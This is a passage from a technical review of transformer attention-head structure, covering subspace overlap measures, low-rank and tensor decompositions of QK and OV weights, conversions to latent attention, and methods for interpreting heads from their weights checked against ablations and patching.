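Perpendicular QK matrices can still read from the same subspace, as the shared-key example shows, so testing for this requires comparing the subspaces themselves. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small. Its measure is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two 64-dimensional subspaces, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. The measure does not depend on the norms of the weights or the basis inside a head. Two random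 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space score $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

The query-query pairing differed most from this baseline. Key-key, value-value, output-output, and query-key also differed clearly from it, while value-output was close to it. These results are better evidence for shared subspaces than the BERT curve, because they are compared with a baseline and unequal norms can't produce them. But the comparison covers pairs of heads throughout the model, so it doesn't show how much of the sharing occurs within one layer's tensor. The measure also counts all 64 directions of a head equally, including those that barely affect its scores.

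### Larger models

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured every head in five language models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each head, Lee compared the spectrum of the QK matrix with that of the scores it produces on 256-token passages from five books, including works by Dickens and Darwin. Lee first subtracted each attending token's average score from its scores, which doesn't change the softmax. The table gives the median number of components needed for 90% of the energy, next to the approximate number for random query and key matrices of the same shape.

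| Model | Head width | Random QK matrix | Trained QK matrix | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 52 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 107 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 104 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 109 | 66 | 10 |

Lee calls the learned spectrum flat in every case and concludes that attention is compressible because of the data, not the weights. The random column, which is not in the paper, supports this only for GPT-2. In the other four models, training has considerably concentrated the spectra of the QK matrices. Those models use RoPE, so the matrix in the table is the one that applies when a token attends to itself, and the spectrum may differ at other distances.

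The gap in rank between the weights and the attention scores is large in all five models. Lee argues that this rules out any fixed compression, because the important directions change with every context. The measurements show how few directions are needed for each text, but not whether those directions differ between texts. If they are mostly the same, a fixed projection could still work well.

### Which directions the inputs use

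The spectrum of a QK matrix does not reflect how much the inputs vary along each direction of the residual stream, and they may hardly vary along some. Suppose a head has the QK matrix $5\, e_1 e_2^\top + e_2 e_3^\top$, whose first term holds 25/26, or 96%, of the energy. Suppose also that the input coordinates vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others. For two unrelated tokens, the first term then contributes scores with a standard deviation of $5 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the second term contributes scores with a standard deviation of 1. The first term therefore accounts for only 20% of the variance in the scores.

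To correct for this, one can weight the matrix by the inputs. If $C$ is the average of $x^\top x$ over the vectors that enter the layer, the energy of

$$C^{1/2}\, W_{QK}\, C^{1/2}$$

is the average squared score, before scaling, between two tokens drawn independently. Its spectrum shows how many directions matter for typical inputs. A direction that matters only in rare texts will still look unimportant.

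Other studies measure the rank of activations directly. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds that queries, keys and values have low stable rank in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with queries and keys generally slightly lower than values. In Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026), the queries and keys of a head need about 50 to 60 of their 128 dimensions to capture 90% of the energy. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the attention output had an effective rank of about 60% of its dimensions, compared with about 90% for the MLP output and the residual stream.

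These figures are hard to compare because they use different measures. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so one dominant direction can keep it low even when there are many others. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of $200/100 = 2$, but its effective rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values, is about 89.

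Stable rank and effective rank also differ widely in trained models. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured GPT-2's attention patterns, the matrices of weights after the softmax, on texts of 1,024 tokens and found a median stable rank of 1.18 and a median effective rank of 314. For comparison, the paper built artificial patterns by placing the singular values of the scores along a diagonal and applying the same softmax. These had a higher stable rank (27.5) but a lower effective rank (95), so which set of patterns has the lower rank depends on the measure.

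Keeping a high share of the energy doesn't guarantee an accurate attention pattern. When Lee kept only the ten largest components of the scores, which hold about 90% to 98% of the energy depending on the model, about 16% to 23% of a typical token's attention still shifted to different tokens after the softmax. With 20 components, 9% to 15% shifted.

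## Replacement experiments: shared factors in trained models and in models trained from scratch

The effect of an error in the attention weights depends on how the rest of the model uses the layer's output. Some researchers have tested this by decomposing a trained model's weights, replacing them with the resulting approximation and measuring how well the model still performs. Others have trained models in factored form from the start.

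### Fitting a CP or Tucker model

Fitting a CP decomposition with $R$ terms means choosing factor matrices $M$, $A$ and $B$ to minimise the squared difference between the QK tensor and the sum of the terms. With $A$ and $B$ fixed, the error is a quadratic function of $M$, so solving a set of linear equations gives the best $M$. The standard algorithm, alternating least squares, updates $M$, $A$ and $B$ in turn until the error stops falling. No update can increase the error, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution, and the result can depend on the starting point.

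There may also be no best solution to find, as when two terms have to fit the rank-3 tensor with slices $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. Treat the slices as the QK matrices of two heads, and let $v = (1,0)^\top$ and $w = (0,1)^\top$. The tensor is then $v \circ v \circ w + v \circ w \circ v + w \circ v \circ v$, and for any $n$,

$$n \left(v + \tfrac{w}{n}\right) \circ \left(v + \tfrac{w}{n}\right) \circ \left(v + \tfrac{w}{n}\right) - n\, v \circ v \circ v$$

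differs from it only by terms of size $1/n$ and smaller. At $n = 10$ the error has a norm of about 0.17, compared with 1.73 for the tensor, and the two terms each have a norm of about 10. At $n = 100$ the error is ten times smaller and the terms are ten times larger. The error never reaches zero, because an exact fit needs three terms, so an algorithm can keep improving a two-term fit by making the terms larger. In head 1, each term then makes a huge contribution that the other almost cancels, and neither describes anything the head does. Penalising large terms prevents this, at some cost in accuracy.

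A best Tucker fit always exists. We can require each factor matrix to have orthonormal columns, which stops the factors from growing, and projecting the tensor onto those columns gives the core. The higher-order SVD uses the leading singular vectors of each flattening as the factors. For a three-mode tensor, its squared error is at most three times the smallest possible. Higher-order orthogonal iteration then refines the factors one mode at a time, but it can also miss the best fit.

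Both kinds of fit weight errors equally in all directions of the residual stream, whether or not the inputs use them. In the earlier example of $5\, e_1 e_2^\top + e_2 e_3^\top$, a one-term fit would therefore drop $e_2 e_3^\top$, which accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores.

### Collaborative attention in trained models

In 2020, Cordonnier and colleagues used CP fits to convert trained layers to collaborative attention with $R$ shared query-key dimensions. Their main test models were DeiT-B, an image classifier, and BERT-base. They converted DeiT-B in under ten minutes on one GPU and didn't retrain it. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each task of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, converted it, and fine-tuned it again.

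| Shared dimensions $R$ | DeiT-B, ImageNet accuracy (%) | BERT-base, GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| 768 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| 512 | 81.6 | – |
| 384 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| 256 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| 128 | – | 77.6 |

With 768 terms the fit can be exact, so the small differences in that row roughly indicate how much scores vary for reasons other than compression. DeiT-B's score drops by no more than that at 512 terms. At 128 terms, BERT's average score falls, but the size of the drop varies by task. Its score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, falls from 54.7 to 43.5, while its accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2 falls only from 91.7% to 89.5%.

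On three of the tasks, Cordonnier and colleagues also measured BERT without the second round of fine-tuning. It kept its performance at 512 dimensions but lost some below that, and the second round restored the lost performance down to 256 dimensions. The result at 512 is therefore evidence about the original weights. The restored score at 256 is weaker evidence because fine-tuning can change how the heads work.

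ALBERT, which reuses one layer's weights at every depth, did worse. Its average fell from 85.3 to 83.1 at 512 dimensions and to 77.9 at 384. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that reuse forces the heads to use different projections. An error in the shared layer may also do more harm because it enters the computation at every depth.

None of these scores shows that heads share query and key dimensions. Keeping the 42 largest singular directions of each of BERT's 12 heads and dropping the other 22 also gives a CP decomposition, with 504 terms, in which every term belongs to a single head. To test for sharing, one would have to compare this truncation with a CP fit of the same size, or check whether the columns of the fitted $M$ have large weights in several heads. Cordonnier and colleagues report neither.

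### *TensorLLM* and the choice of basis

*TensorLLM* compresses all four attention matrices together. It stacks a whole layer's matrices into a $d \times d_h \times 4 \times H$ array, with the output matrices transposed to match the others. It then uses higher-order orthogonal iteration to fit shared factors for every mode except the head mode, which stays uncompressed.

The experiments compressed one layer at a time, without retraining, in RoBERTa (125 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion), and tested each model on four question-answering and classification datasets. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. GPT-J improved the most, from 51.8% to 68.8% on questions drawn from Wikidata, with the layer's attention weights compressed 47-fold. The best settings differed by dataset, so no single compressed version of a model achieved all of its gains.

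The paper's headline compression of about 250 times comes from GPT-J on HotPotQA, where accuracy rose from 19.6% to 20.2%, but the loss on the correct answers also rose, from 3.40 to 4.49. For LLaMA 2 on the same dataset, accuracy improved by two points while the loss rose from 3.15 to 9.80. The attention weights of one of GPT-J's 28 layers are about 1% of the model. Compressing them 247-fold leaves about 270,000 numbers out of 67 million, which may be close to switching the layer's attention off. The paper attributes the gains to removing noise and keeping a subspace that the heads share. Switching the layer's attention off would be a useful control, since any resulting gain could not come from a shared subspace.

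An ablation on GPT-J supports compressing the matrices jointly. On the Wikidata questions, compressing only the query, key, value or output weights reduced accuracy to between 48.8% and 51.0%, whereas compressing all four produced the large gain. But the factors that produce this gain depend on the bases inside the heads, which the model's function does not fix. An invertible change of basis turns the four slices of head $h$ into

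$$W_Q^h G_h, \qquad W_K^h G_h^{-\top}, \qquad W_V^h N_h, \qquad W_O^{h\top} N_h^{-\top},$$

and the layer's output stays the same. The table lists the effect on each flattening of the stack.

| Mode of the stack | Size | Can its rank change? | Can its singular values change if $G_h$ and $N_h$ are rotations? | Compressed in *TensorLLM*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $d$ | no | no | yes |
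| Width of a head | $d_h$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Type of matrix | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Head | $H$ | yes | yes | no |

The residual-stream mode is the safest. Its flattening places all the slices side by side, and a change of basis only recombines columns within each slice, so the span of the columns stays the same. Rotations also preserve the singular values, but other invertible matrices change both the singular values and the directions that a truncated fit keeps.

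The width mode is the most arbitrary, because it treats column 5 of one head's query matrix as the counterpart of column 5 of another head's value matrix. Suppose two heads have width 2 and the second column of each of their matrices is zero. The width mode then has rank 1, and a fit with one shared width direction is exact. Swapping the two columns in every matrix of the second head doesn't change the layer's function, but it raises the rank of the width mode to 2. If the heads have equal energy, a fit with one direction then loses half of the total energy.

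The type mode depends on inner products between matrices of different types. A change of basis within a head preserves the inner product of its query and key matrices, which is the trace of its QK matrix, and the inner product of its value and transposed output matrices. But a change of basis does not preserve the inner product of a query matrix with a value matrix, and unless it is a rotation, it also changes the lengths of the matrices.

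GPT-J applies RoPE to some of each head's dimensions and LLaMA 2 to all of them. This makes the query and key columns less arbitrary, because a given rotation plane, such as plane 5, turns at the same speed in every head. The value and output columns remain as arbitrary. One could measure how much the choice of basis matters by applying random changes of basis to each head before the decomposition. If the gains remained at the same ranks, they would not depend on the particular width factor that the fit found.

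### Fitting the QK and OV tensors directly

Klein and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying out the QK and OV matrices first and then applying the higher-order SVD to the two stacked tensors. They converted pretrained vision transformers to this form, called Tucker Attention, and trained them for 10 epochs on ImageNet or 20 on the smaller CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, Tucker Attention needed almost ten times fewer attention parameters than GQA or MLA for similar accuracy, averaged over five runs. Reducing the head rank to 2 or below did more harm than reducing the query and key ranks, so these models seem to need more than two distinct head patterns per layer.

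Part of the advantage may come from better starting points. The GQA models started with only some of the original key-value heads. The MLA models with a shared latent space used a compression matrix fitted to the keys for the values too. Both could have started from a closer approximation. All the models then went through further training, so the comparison measures both how closely each design fits the original weights and how well it recovers from its conversion.

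### Converting GQA models to MLA

Conversion to multi-head latent attention (MLA) is the most developed practical use of shared factors in trained models. *TransMLA* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first rewrites grouped-query attention (GQA) exactly, by placing the keys of all groups side by side in one wide latent vector and giving each query head a matrix of ones and zeros that selects its group's part. This turns any GQA layer into an MLA layer with the same cache size, although not every MLA layer can become a GQA layer. The rewriting works for any weights, so only the compression that follows can provide evidence about the trained ones.

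RoPE complicates that compression. After the merger, each rotation speed occurs once per key-value head. Meng and colleagues prove that rotating the queries and keys across heads leaves the scores unchanged if the rotation mixes only planes of the same speed and treats both coordinates of a plane alike. They use principal component analysis (PCA) of the keys to find rotations that move as much of the variation as possible into the planes of the first head. To concentrate the variation further, they also treat neighbouring speeds as equal. They then keep RoPE only in the first head, which makes the conversion approximate, and compress the other heads' keys together with the values.

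For LLaMA-2-7B, which has separate keys and values for each head, this reduced the cache by 68.75%, from 8,192 numbers per token in each layer to 2,560. Without retraining, performance on six benchmarks fell by 1.65%, compared with 21.85% for MHA2MLA, another conversion method. A 93% reduction leaves about 576 numbers, the same number DeepSeek-V3 stores. At that size the converted model still gave meaningful responses, and training on 6 billion tokens restored most of its performance.

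The fixed compression in *TransMLA* does little damage at 2,560 numbers, even without retraining. This is some evidence against Lee's argument that the important directions of attention change too much between texts for a fixed compression to work. The evidence is less clear at 576 numbers, because the model needed further training.

Compressing keys and values together again depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Meng and colleagues found that the keys were much larger than the values, so a joint PCA kept mostly key directions and discarded information from the values. Rescaling the two to similar sizes first improved the results considerably. But the model's function doesn't fix their relative size, because multiplying the keys by a constant and dividing the queries by it leaves the attention scores unchanged. Balancing keys and values is a sensible convention, but another convention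 would select a different latent space. The same is true of the method in *Freeze the Decoder, Heal the Encoder* (2026). It applies an SVD to the stacked key and value weights of two 7-billion-parameter models, keeps 512 dimensions, and repairs the result with a short fine-tune of 5 to 12 million tokens.

*CARE* (2026) weights the SVD by the covariance of the layer's inputs, so that the fit minimises errors in activations instead of weights. This is the better criterion for studying mechanisms. *CARE* also gives more dimensions to layers that are harder to compress. *GQLA* (2026) preserves the source model's groups during conversion, which makes it easier to match the converted model's heads with the original ones.

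### Collaborative attention trained from scratch

A model trained in factored form can adapt to its constraints, so its score shows what the design can learn, not how a model would be organised without them. Cordonnier and colleagues trained 8-head English-to-German translation models and compared collaborative attention with standard attention with the same total number of query and key dimensions. They scored the models using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human references.

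| Total query/key dimensions | Standard, BLEU | Collaborative, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

This is a good control because the models in each row have almost the same number of parameters. Pooling the dimensions helps most when there are few of them, and with 128 dimensions the collaborative model matches the full-size standard one. With 64 dimensions in total, a standard head has a QK matrix of rank at most 8, while a collaborative head can use all 64. This higher rank could produce the gain even if heads don't naturally use the same features and weight the shared dimensions very differently. The larger dot products also slow training, which took 21 hours instead of 18 at 512 dimensions.

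In a three-layer version of DeiT-B trained from scratch, halving the query and key dimensions from 768 to 384 left accuracy at 68.1% with ordinary separate heads. Collaborative attention reached 68.2% at that size. Half of the dimensions were therefore unnecessary even without sharing. Sharing helped only at 192 dimensions, where collaborative attention scored 68.0% and standard attention 67.5%.

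### Tucker Attention trained from scratch

Klein and colleagues trained their GPT-2-sized models both with position vectors added to the residual stream and with RoPE. The sizes in the table assume two bytes per parameter. The ranks listed for Tucker Attention are for the head, query and key modes. Its OV tensor has the same head rank, and the other two ranks apply to outputs and values.

| Attention | Attention weights (MB) | Validation loss | Validation loss with RoPE |
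|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.6 | 2.861 | 2.831 |
| GQA, 4 key-value heads | 37.7 | 2.896 | 2.851 |
| GQA, 2 key-value heads | 33.0 | 2.869 | 2.872 |
| MLA, latent widths 128 | 26.0 | 2.937 | 2.885 |
| Tucker (8, 128, 128) | 15.7 | 2.868 | 2.881 |
| Tucker (8, 64, 64) | 6.3 | 2.950 | 2.950 |

Without RoPE, the larger Tucker model comes within 0.007 of standard attention's loss with 28% as many attention weights. A GQA layer with four key-value heads can reproduce any layer with two, but in these runs its loss was 0.027 higher than the two-head version's. Gaps of that size can therefore arise from training, so the 0.007 difference is weak evidence about which design is better. With RoPE, the gap between the Tucker model and standard attention widens to 0.050. Standard attention improves with RoPE, but this Tucker model gets slightly worse, possibly because its version of RoPE rotates a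 shared key vector instead of each head's own.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether maximal multilinear rank predicts performance. They built an MLA layer whose QK tensor has the same maximal ranks as the QK tensor in GQA with two key-value heads. The MLA model had a loss of 2.882 and an average downstream accuracy of 47.19%, compared with 2.869 and 47.20% for GQA. These similar scores agree with the prediction, but they are weak evidence that rank determines performance, because the larger Tucker model has much lower ranks and about the same loss.

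The GPT-2 runs show that eight shared core slices are enough for twelve heads to reach a similar loss, but not that standard attention has only eight patterns to combine. In the larger models that O'Neill and colleagues measured, the QK matrices of standard heads were almost perpendicular to one another. If twelve perpendicular heads had equal norms, reducing them to eight slices would discard a third of their energy. A standard model may therefore spread its heads over more directions than it needs for a good score.

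On a small Shakespeare dataset, cutting the head rank from 6 to 4 at query and key ranks of 32 raised the loss by only 0.002, from 3.987 to 3.989. Cutting the query and key ranks from 64 to 32, at a head rank of 6, raised it by 0.058. This suggests the head mode is easier to compress when a model learns under the constraint, although the test is much smaller than the web-text runs.

The largest experiment used a Llama-style model with about 1 billion parameters. Tucker Attention with ranks (32, 128, 128) had a validation loss of 2.65 with 33.5 million attention parameters. The default GQA design had a loss of 2.61 with 168 million, and standard attention had 2.55 with 268 million. (The paper's table labels these sizes as megabytes, but they match parameter counts in millions.) MLA with latent widths of 128 had a higher loss than Tucker Attention, 2.68, with 93 million. Tucker Attention's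 perplexity was 14.29, about 11% higher than standard attention's 12.87.

These runs test only whether 128 shared directions per mode are enough for all 32 heads. They keep the full head rank of 32, so they provide no evidence that heads are redundant. Klein and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also left out standard attention with narrower heads, the control that made the translation results informative. Without it, we can't tell how much of the saving depends on sharing and how much on standard attention having more dimensions than it needs.

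### Tensor Product Attention

Zhang and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal across designs by adjusting the number of heads. They trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks. The table includes a variant of Tensor Product Attention that factors only the keys and values.

| Attention | 353M parameters, accuracy (%) | 773M parameters, accuracy (%) |
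|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.11 | 52.52 |
| MQA | 50.44 | 52.13 |
| GQA | 50.35 | 52.30 |
| MLA | 50.13 | 53.32 |
| Tensor Product | 51.41 | 53.10 |
| Tensor Product, keys and values only | 50.04 | 53.52 |

Both variants also generally had lower validation losses than the other designs. Accuracy is less consistent, with the keys-and-values variant ranking last at the smaller size and first at the larger. This is a fairer test of efficiency than the Tucker runs because the parameter counts are equal, but designs that need fewer parameters per head get more heads, which could itself improve performance.

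The results show that low-rank activations are enough for good performance at these sizes. Because the layer factors activations instead of weights, the results don't show whether the fixed QK tensor of a standard model has a low-rank structure.

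## Reading heads from their weights alone, checked against behaviour

Compressing a layer shows how many dimensions it needs, but not what any one head does. To learn that, researchers usually run the model on many texts and record where the head attends and what it writes, so the results depend on which texts they chose. Reading the head's weights avoids that problem, but researchers must still check their interpretation separately against the head's behaviour.

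The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply out the head's QK and OV matrices, which removes the arbitrary basis inside the head.
2. Take the singular value decomposition. Each term $\sigma_\ell\, p_\ell r_\ell^\top$ of the OV matrix pairs a direction that the head reads, $p_\ell$, with a direction that it writes, $r_\ell$.
3. Compare these directions with something familiar. The model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns a residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so $r_\ell^\top W_U$ lists the tokens that the direction promotes. One can also compare $r_\ell$ with the directions that later heads read.
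4. Run the model to test the reading. An ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces an internal vector with the one the model computed on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

### The invariance test

A number computed from the weights describes what a model does only if every set of weights that computes the same function gives the same number. Kim's routine check for this is to rewrite the weights without changing the function, run both versions to confirm that their outputs agree, and recompute the number. The gradient rankings of heads that Kim studied fail this check. Some tools for storing weights at lower precision also rewrite the weights without changing the function, by first rescaling neighbouring matrices against each other.

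The composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes, passes the test for changes of basis inside a head. For queries it is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\|W_{OV}^{h}\, W_{QK}^{g}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F\, \|W_{QK}^{g}\|_F},$$

where $h$ is the earlier head, $g$ the later one, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small would score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses only $W_O^h$ and $W_Q^g$, and this shortcut fails the test.

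Suppose the later head is head 1 of the $d=4$ example, without RoPE, and the earlier head writes only along $e_1$. The composition score and the shortcut are then both 0.71. Multiplying the first query column by 10 and dividing the first key column by 10 leaves the QK matrix and the composition score unchanged but raises the shortcut to 0.995. The opposite rescaling lowers the shortcut to 0.10.

The composition score fails at least one version of the test. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it changes substantially under a standard preprocessing of the weights that doesn't change the model's predictions. They also object that the score changes if one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads. This objection is weaker, because rotating the residual stream leaves the score unchanged, and a more general matrix would also change the angles between subspaces, which their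 own measure depends on.

### What a head writes

Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that copy, meaning heads that raise the scores of the tokens they attend to. They multiplied the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices to get $M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$, which has a row for each attended token and a column for each token whose score changes. If a head copies, $M$ should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but don't prove it. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score.

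In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected the singular vectors of OV and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model label the resulting lists of tokens, many of which had a clear theme. Millidge and Black used only the vectors that a head writes, so *Traveling Words* (2023) added the vectors that a head reads. Most heads in GPT-2's last layer had interpretable patterns, including one whose directions mostly concerned jobs and industries. Only one head in layer 5 had such patterns, and no head in layer 0 did.

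Elhelo and Geva (2024) ran the largest test of OV readings in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They worked with the whole table $M$ instead of its singular vectors. For a relation such as country to capital, they collected pairs of tokens and counted how often the second token was among the top-scoring tokens in the first token's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama's larger vocabulary. A head "implements" the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. They tested 20 relations in six models of up to 70 billion parameters.

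They then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based and measured scores was 0.85 for capitals and 0.86 for antonyms, but only 0.49 for matching products to companies. For a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the other tokens in the prompt.

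The ablations are stronger evidence. Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 in most models, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads. They also measured how well the model did on other relations after the highest-scoring heads were removed. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact model | Random heads removed | Relation heads removed | Other relations, intact | Other relations, relation heads removed |
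|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Copying any token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The damage is almost entirely specific to the relation for capitals and languages but not for comparatives, so the comparative heads evidently have other functions too. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

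The method uses no QK matrix, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not when it would do so. In GPT-2 small it recovered the heads that earlier work had found to copy names, and 25 more with a similar OV matrix. Whether those 25 ever copy a name in ordinary text depends on where they attend. The method is also limited to describing heads through tokens in the vocabulary. When Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to describe the most prominent mappings of 2,224 heads, it found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Early layers may well work with features that no single token can name.

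### Channels between heads

Most work on communication between heads uses one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, mover heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads make the mover heads less likely to copy the repeated name. One mover head is 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9.

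Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the composition score between whole heads too noisy to be useful here, since heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately against head 9.9. In head 8.6, one term scored five standard deviations above the average term. The square of the whole-head score is the average of the terms' squared scores, weighted by their energy, so 63 unrelated terms can mask one strong one.

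The inhibition signal is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Setting the best-scoring term of an inhibition head to zero usually reduced this signal by 7% to 14%. Keeping only the best-scoring term in each inhibition head left a signal of 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the term with the largest singular value left 0.04, so a large singular value is a poor guide to which part of a head matters for a task.

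Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions between prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases, compared with 45% for a direction that other researchers had optimised for the purpose.

In a harder task, the model had to name the one item missing from a repeated list. Moving the activations within a space of three such directions raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three-item lists. Where the activations were moved depended on the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows that the directions control which item the model picks, not that the model can recall better unaided.

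The method failed on the best-known case, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head. Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding term linking the two. One plausible reason is that choosing between two names needs only one dimension, while passing on the identity of any token in the vocabulary needs many. A search for single strong terms would miss a channel spread across many dimensions.

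As expected, a measure of whole subspaces does better there. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that a later head reads from. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the overlap was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each made up of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. The composition score identified only one of these pairs.

They also tested whether the highest-ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small contained the 36 heads (of 144) with known roles in the name task. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. Subspace overlap scored 0.395 on average and the composition score 0.265, barely better than chance. The shortcut that fails the invariance test scored 0.303. A statistic that depends on the basis can still be informative about one set of trained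 weights, because training doesn't choose the basis at random. But changing the basis can change the statistic without changing the function the model computes, so the statistic can't support a claim about that function.

Measuring overlap in the weights also showed that head 4.7 of GPT-2 small is connected to unusually many other heads. Its role became clear only when the model was run and its attention patterns showed that it mostly attends to the current token.

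Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the singular vectors of QK matrices in a different way. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the name task and split each attention score into its singular terms,

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_{\ell} \sigma_\ell\, (x_i p_\ell)(r_\ell^\top x_j^\top),$$

with the biases included through an extra coordinate. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often just two or three.

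Franco and Crovella's rule drops terms that cancel, so it can produce small sets even from random terms. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, only four or five would remain. A set of two or three behind a strong attention score is more convincing than a set of 20. They also found that the relevant terms change with the input, so the weights give the possible channels, but you have to run the model to see which ones a head is using.

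In later work, *Beyond Components* (2025) assigns three functions to singular directions inside head 9.6 of GPT-2. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a set of gates that open when two tokens match a pair of QK singular vectors and the attended token also matches an OV singular vector. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies singular value decomposition to MLP weights.

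### Perpendicular vectors and features that may not be

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can mix features that are not. The earlier head with two rules, $W_{QK} = f_1 g_1^\top + f_2 g_2^\top$, has query features 60 degrees apart. If all the vectors have length one and the key features $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The first singular term pairs the sum of $f_1$ and $f_2$ with the sum of $g_1$ and $g_2$, up to scale, and the second pairs their differences. If we projected these terms onto the vocabulary, the first would look like one broad rule and the second like a contrast, and neither actual rule would appear.

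Another difficulty is that a head of width 64 has only 64 singular pairs, though it may respond to more features than that. Also, when two singular values are close, a slight change in the weights can thoroughly mix their singular vectors. The GPT-2 QK spectra that Lee measured are nearly flat, which means that many of their singular values are close.

One empirical reply is that if single singular directions were mostly arbitrary mixtures, ablating or patching one would rarely have the specific effects that Merullo and colleagues observed. This is a good defence of the few directions that have passed such a test, but not of the other terms in the same heads.

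Another reply is that Staats and colleagues found that singular vectors overlap with the main directions of variation in the activations. This shows that the weights respond to directions in which the inputs vary, but it doesn't show that either set of vectors consists of features, because the main directions are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which are also perpendicular by construction.

The safest response is to use the span of several singular vectors, as Franco and Crovella do when they trace a signal. A span can contain features at any angle to one another, but it does not identify them individually. Decomposing each head separately may also be the wrong starting point, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports learned components of the query and key weights that are spread over all the heads in a layer.

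### What RoPE and GQA allow us to compare

RoPE makes the QK matrix change with the distance between tokens, which makes query and key composition difficult to compute. Merullo and colleagues say they can't compute it in models with RoPE and attribute this to a nonlinearity between queries and keys, but the rotation is linear at any fixed distance. In the $d=4$ example, a query feature $e_1$ matches a key feature $e_2$ at offset zero, but after a quarter turn it lowers the score for $e_3$ instead. Reading a head from its offset-zero matrix may therefore give the wrong answer for tokens further apart.

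Some weight comparisons still work with RoPE, because it doesn't change the OV matrices, and the subspaces that a head's queries and keys read from are the same at every distance between tokens.

GQA causes a different problem. Heads in a group share key and value subspaces by design, so Yamagiwa and colleagues got many ties when they ranked heads by overlap in Qwen2-0.5B, which uses GQA.

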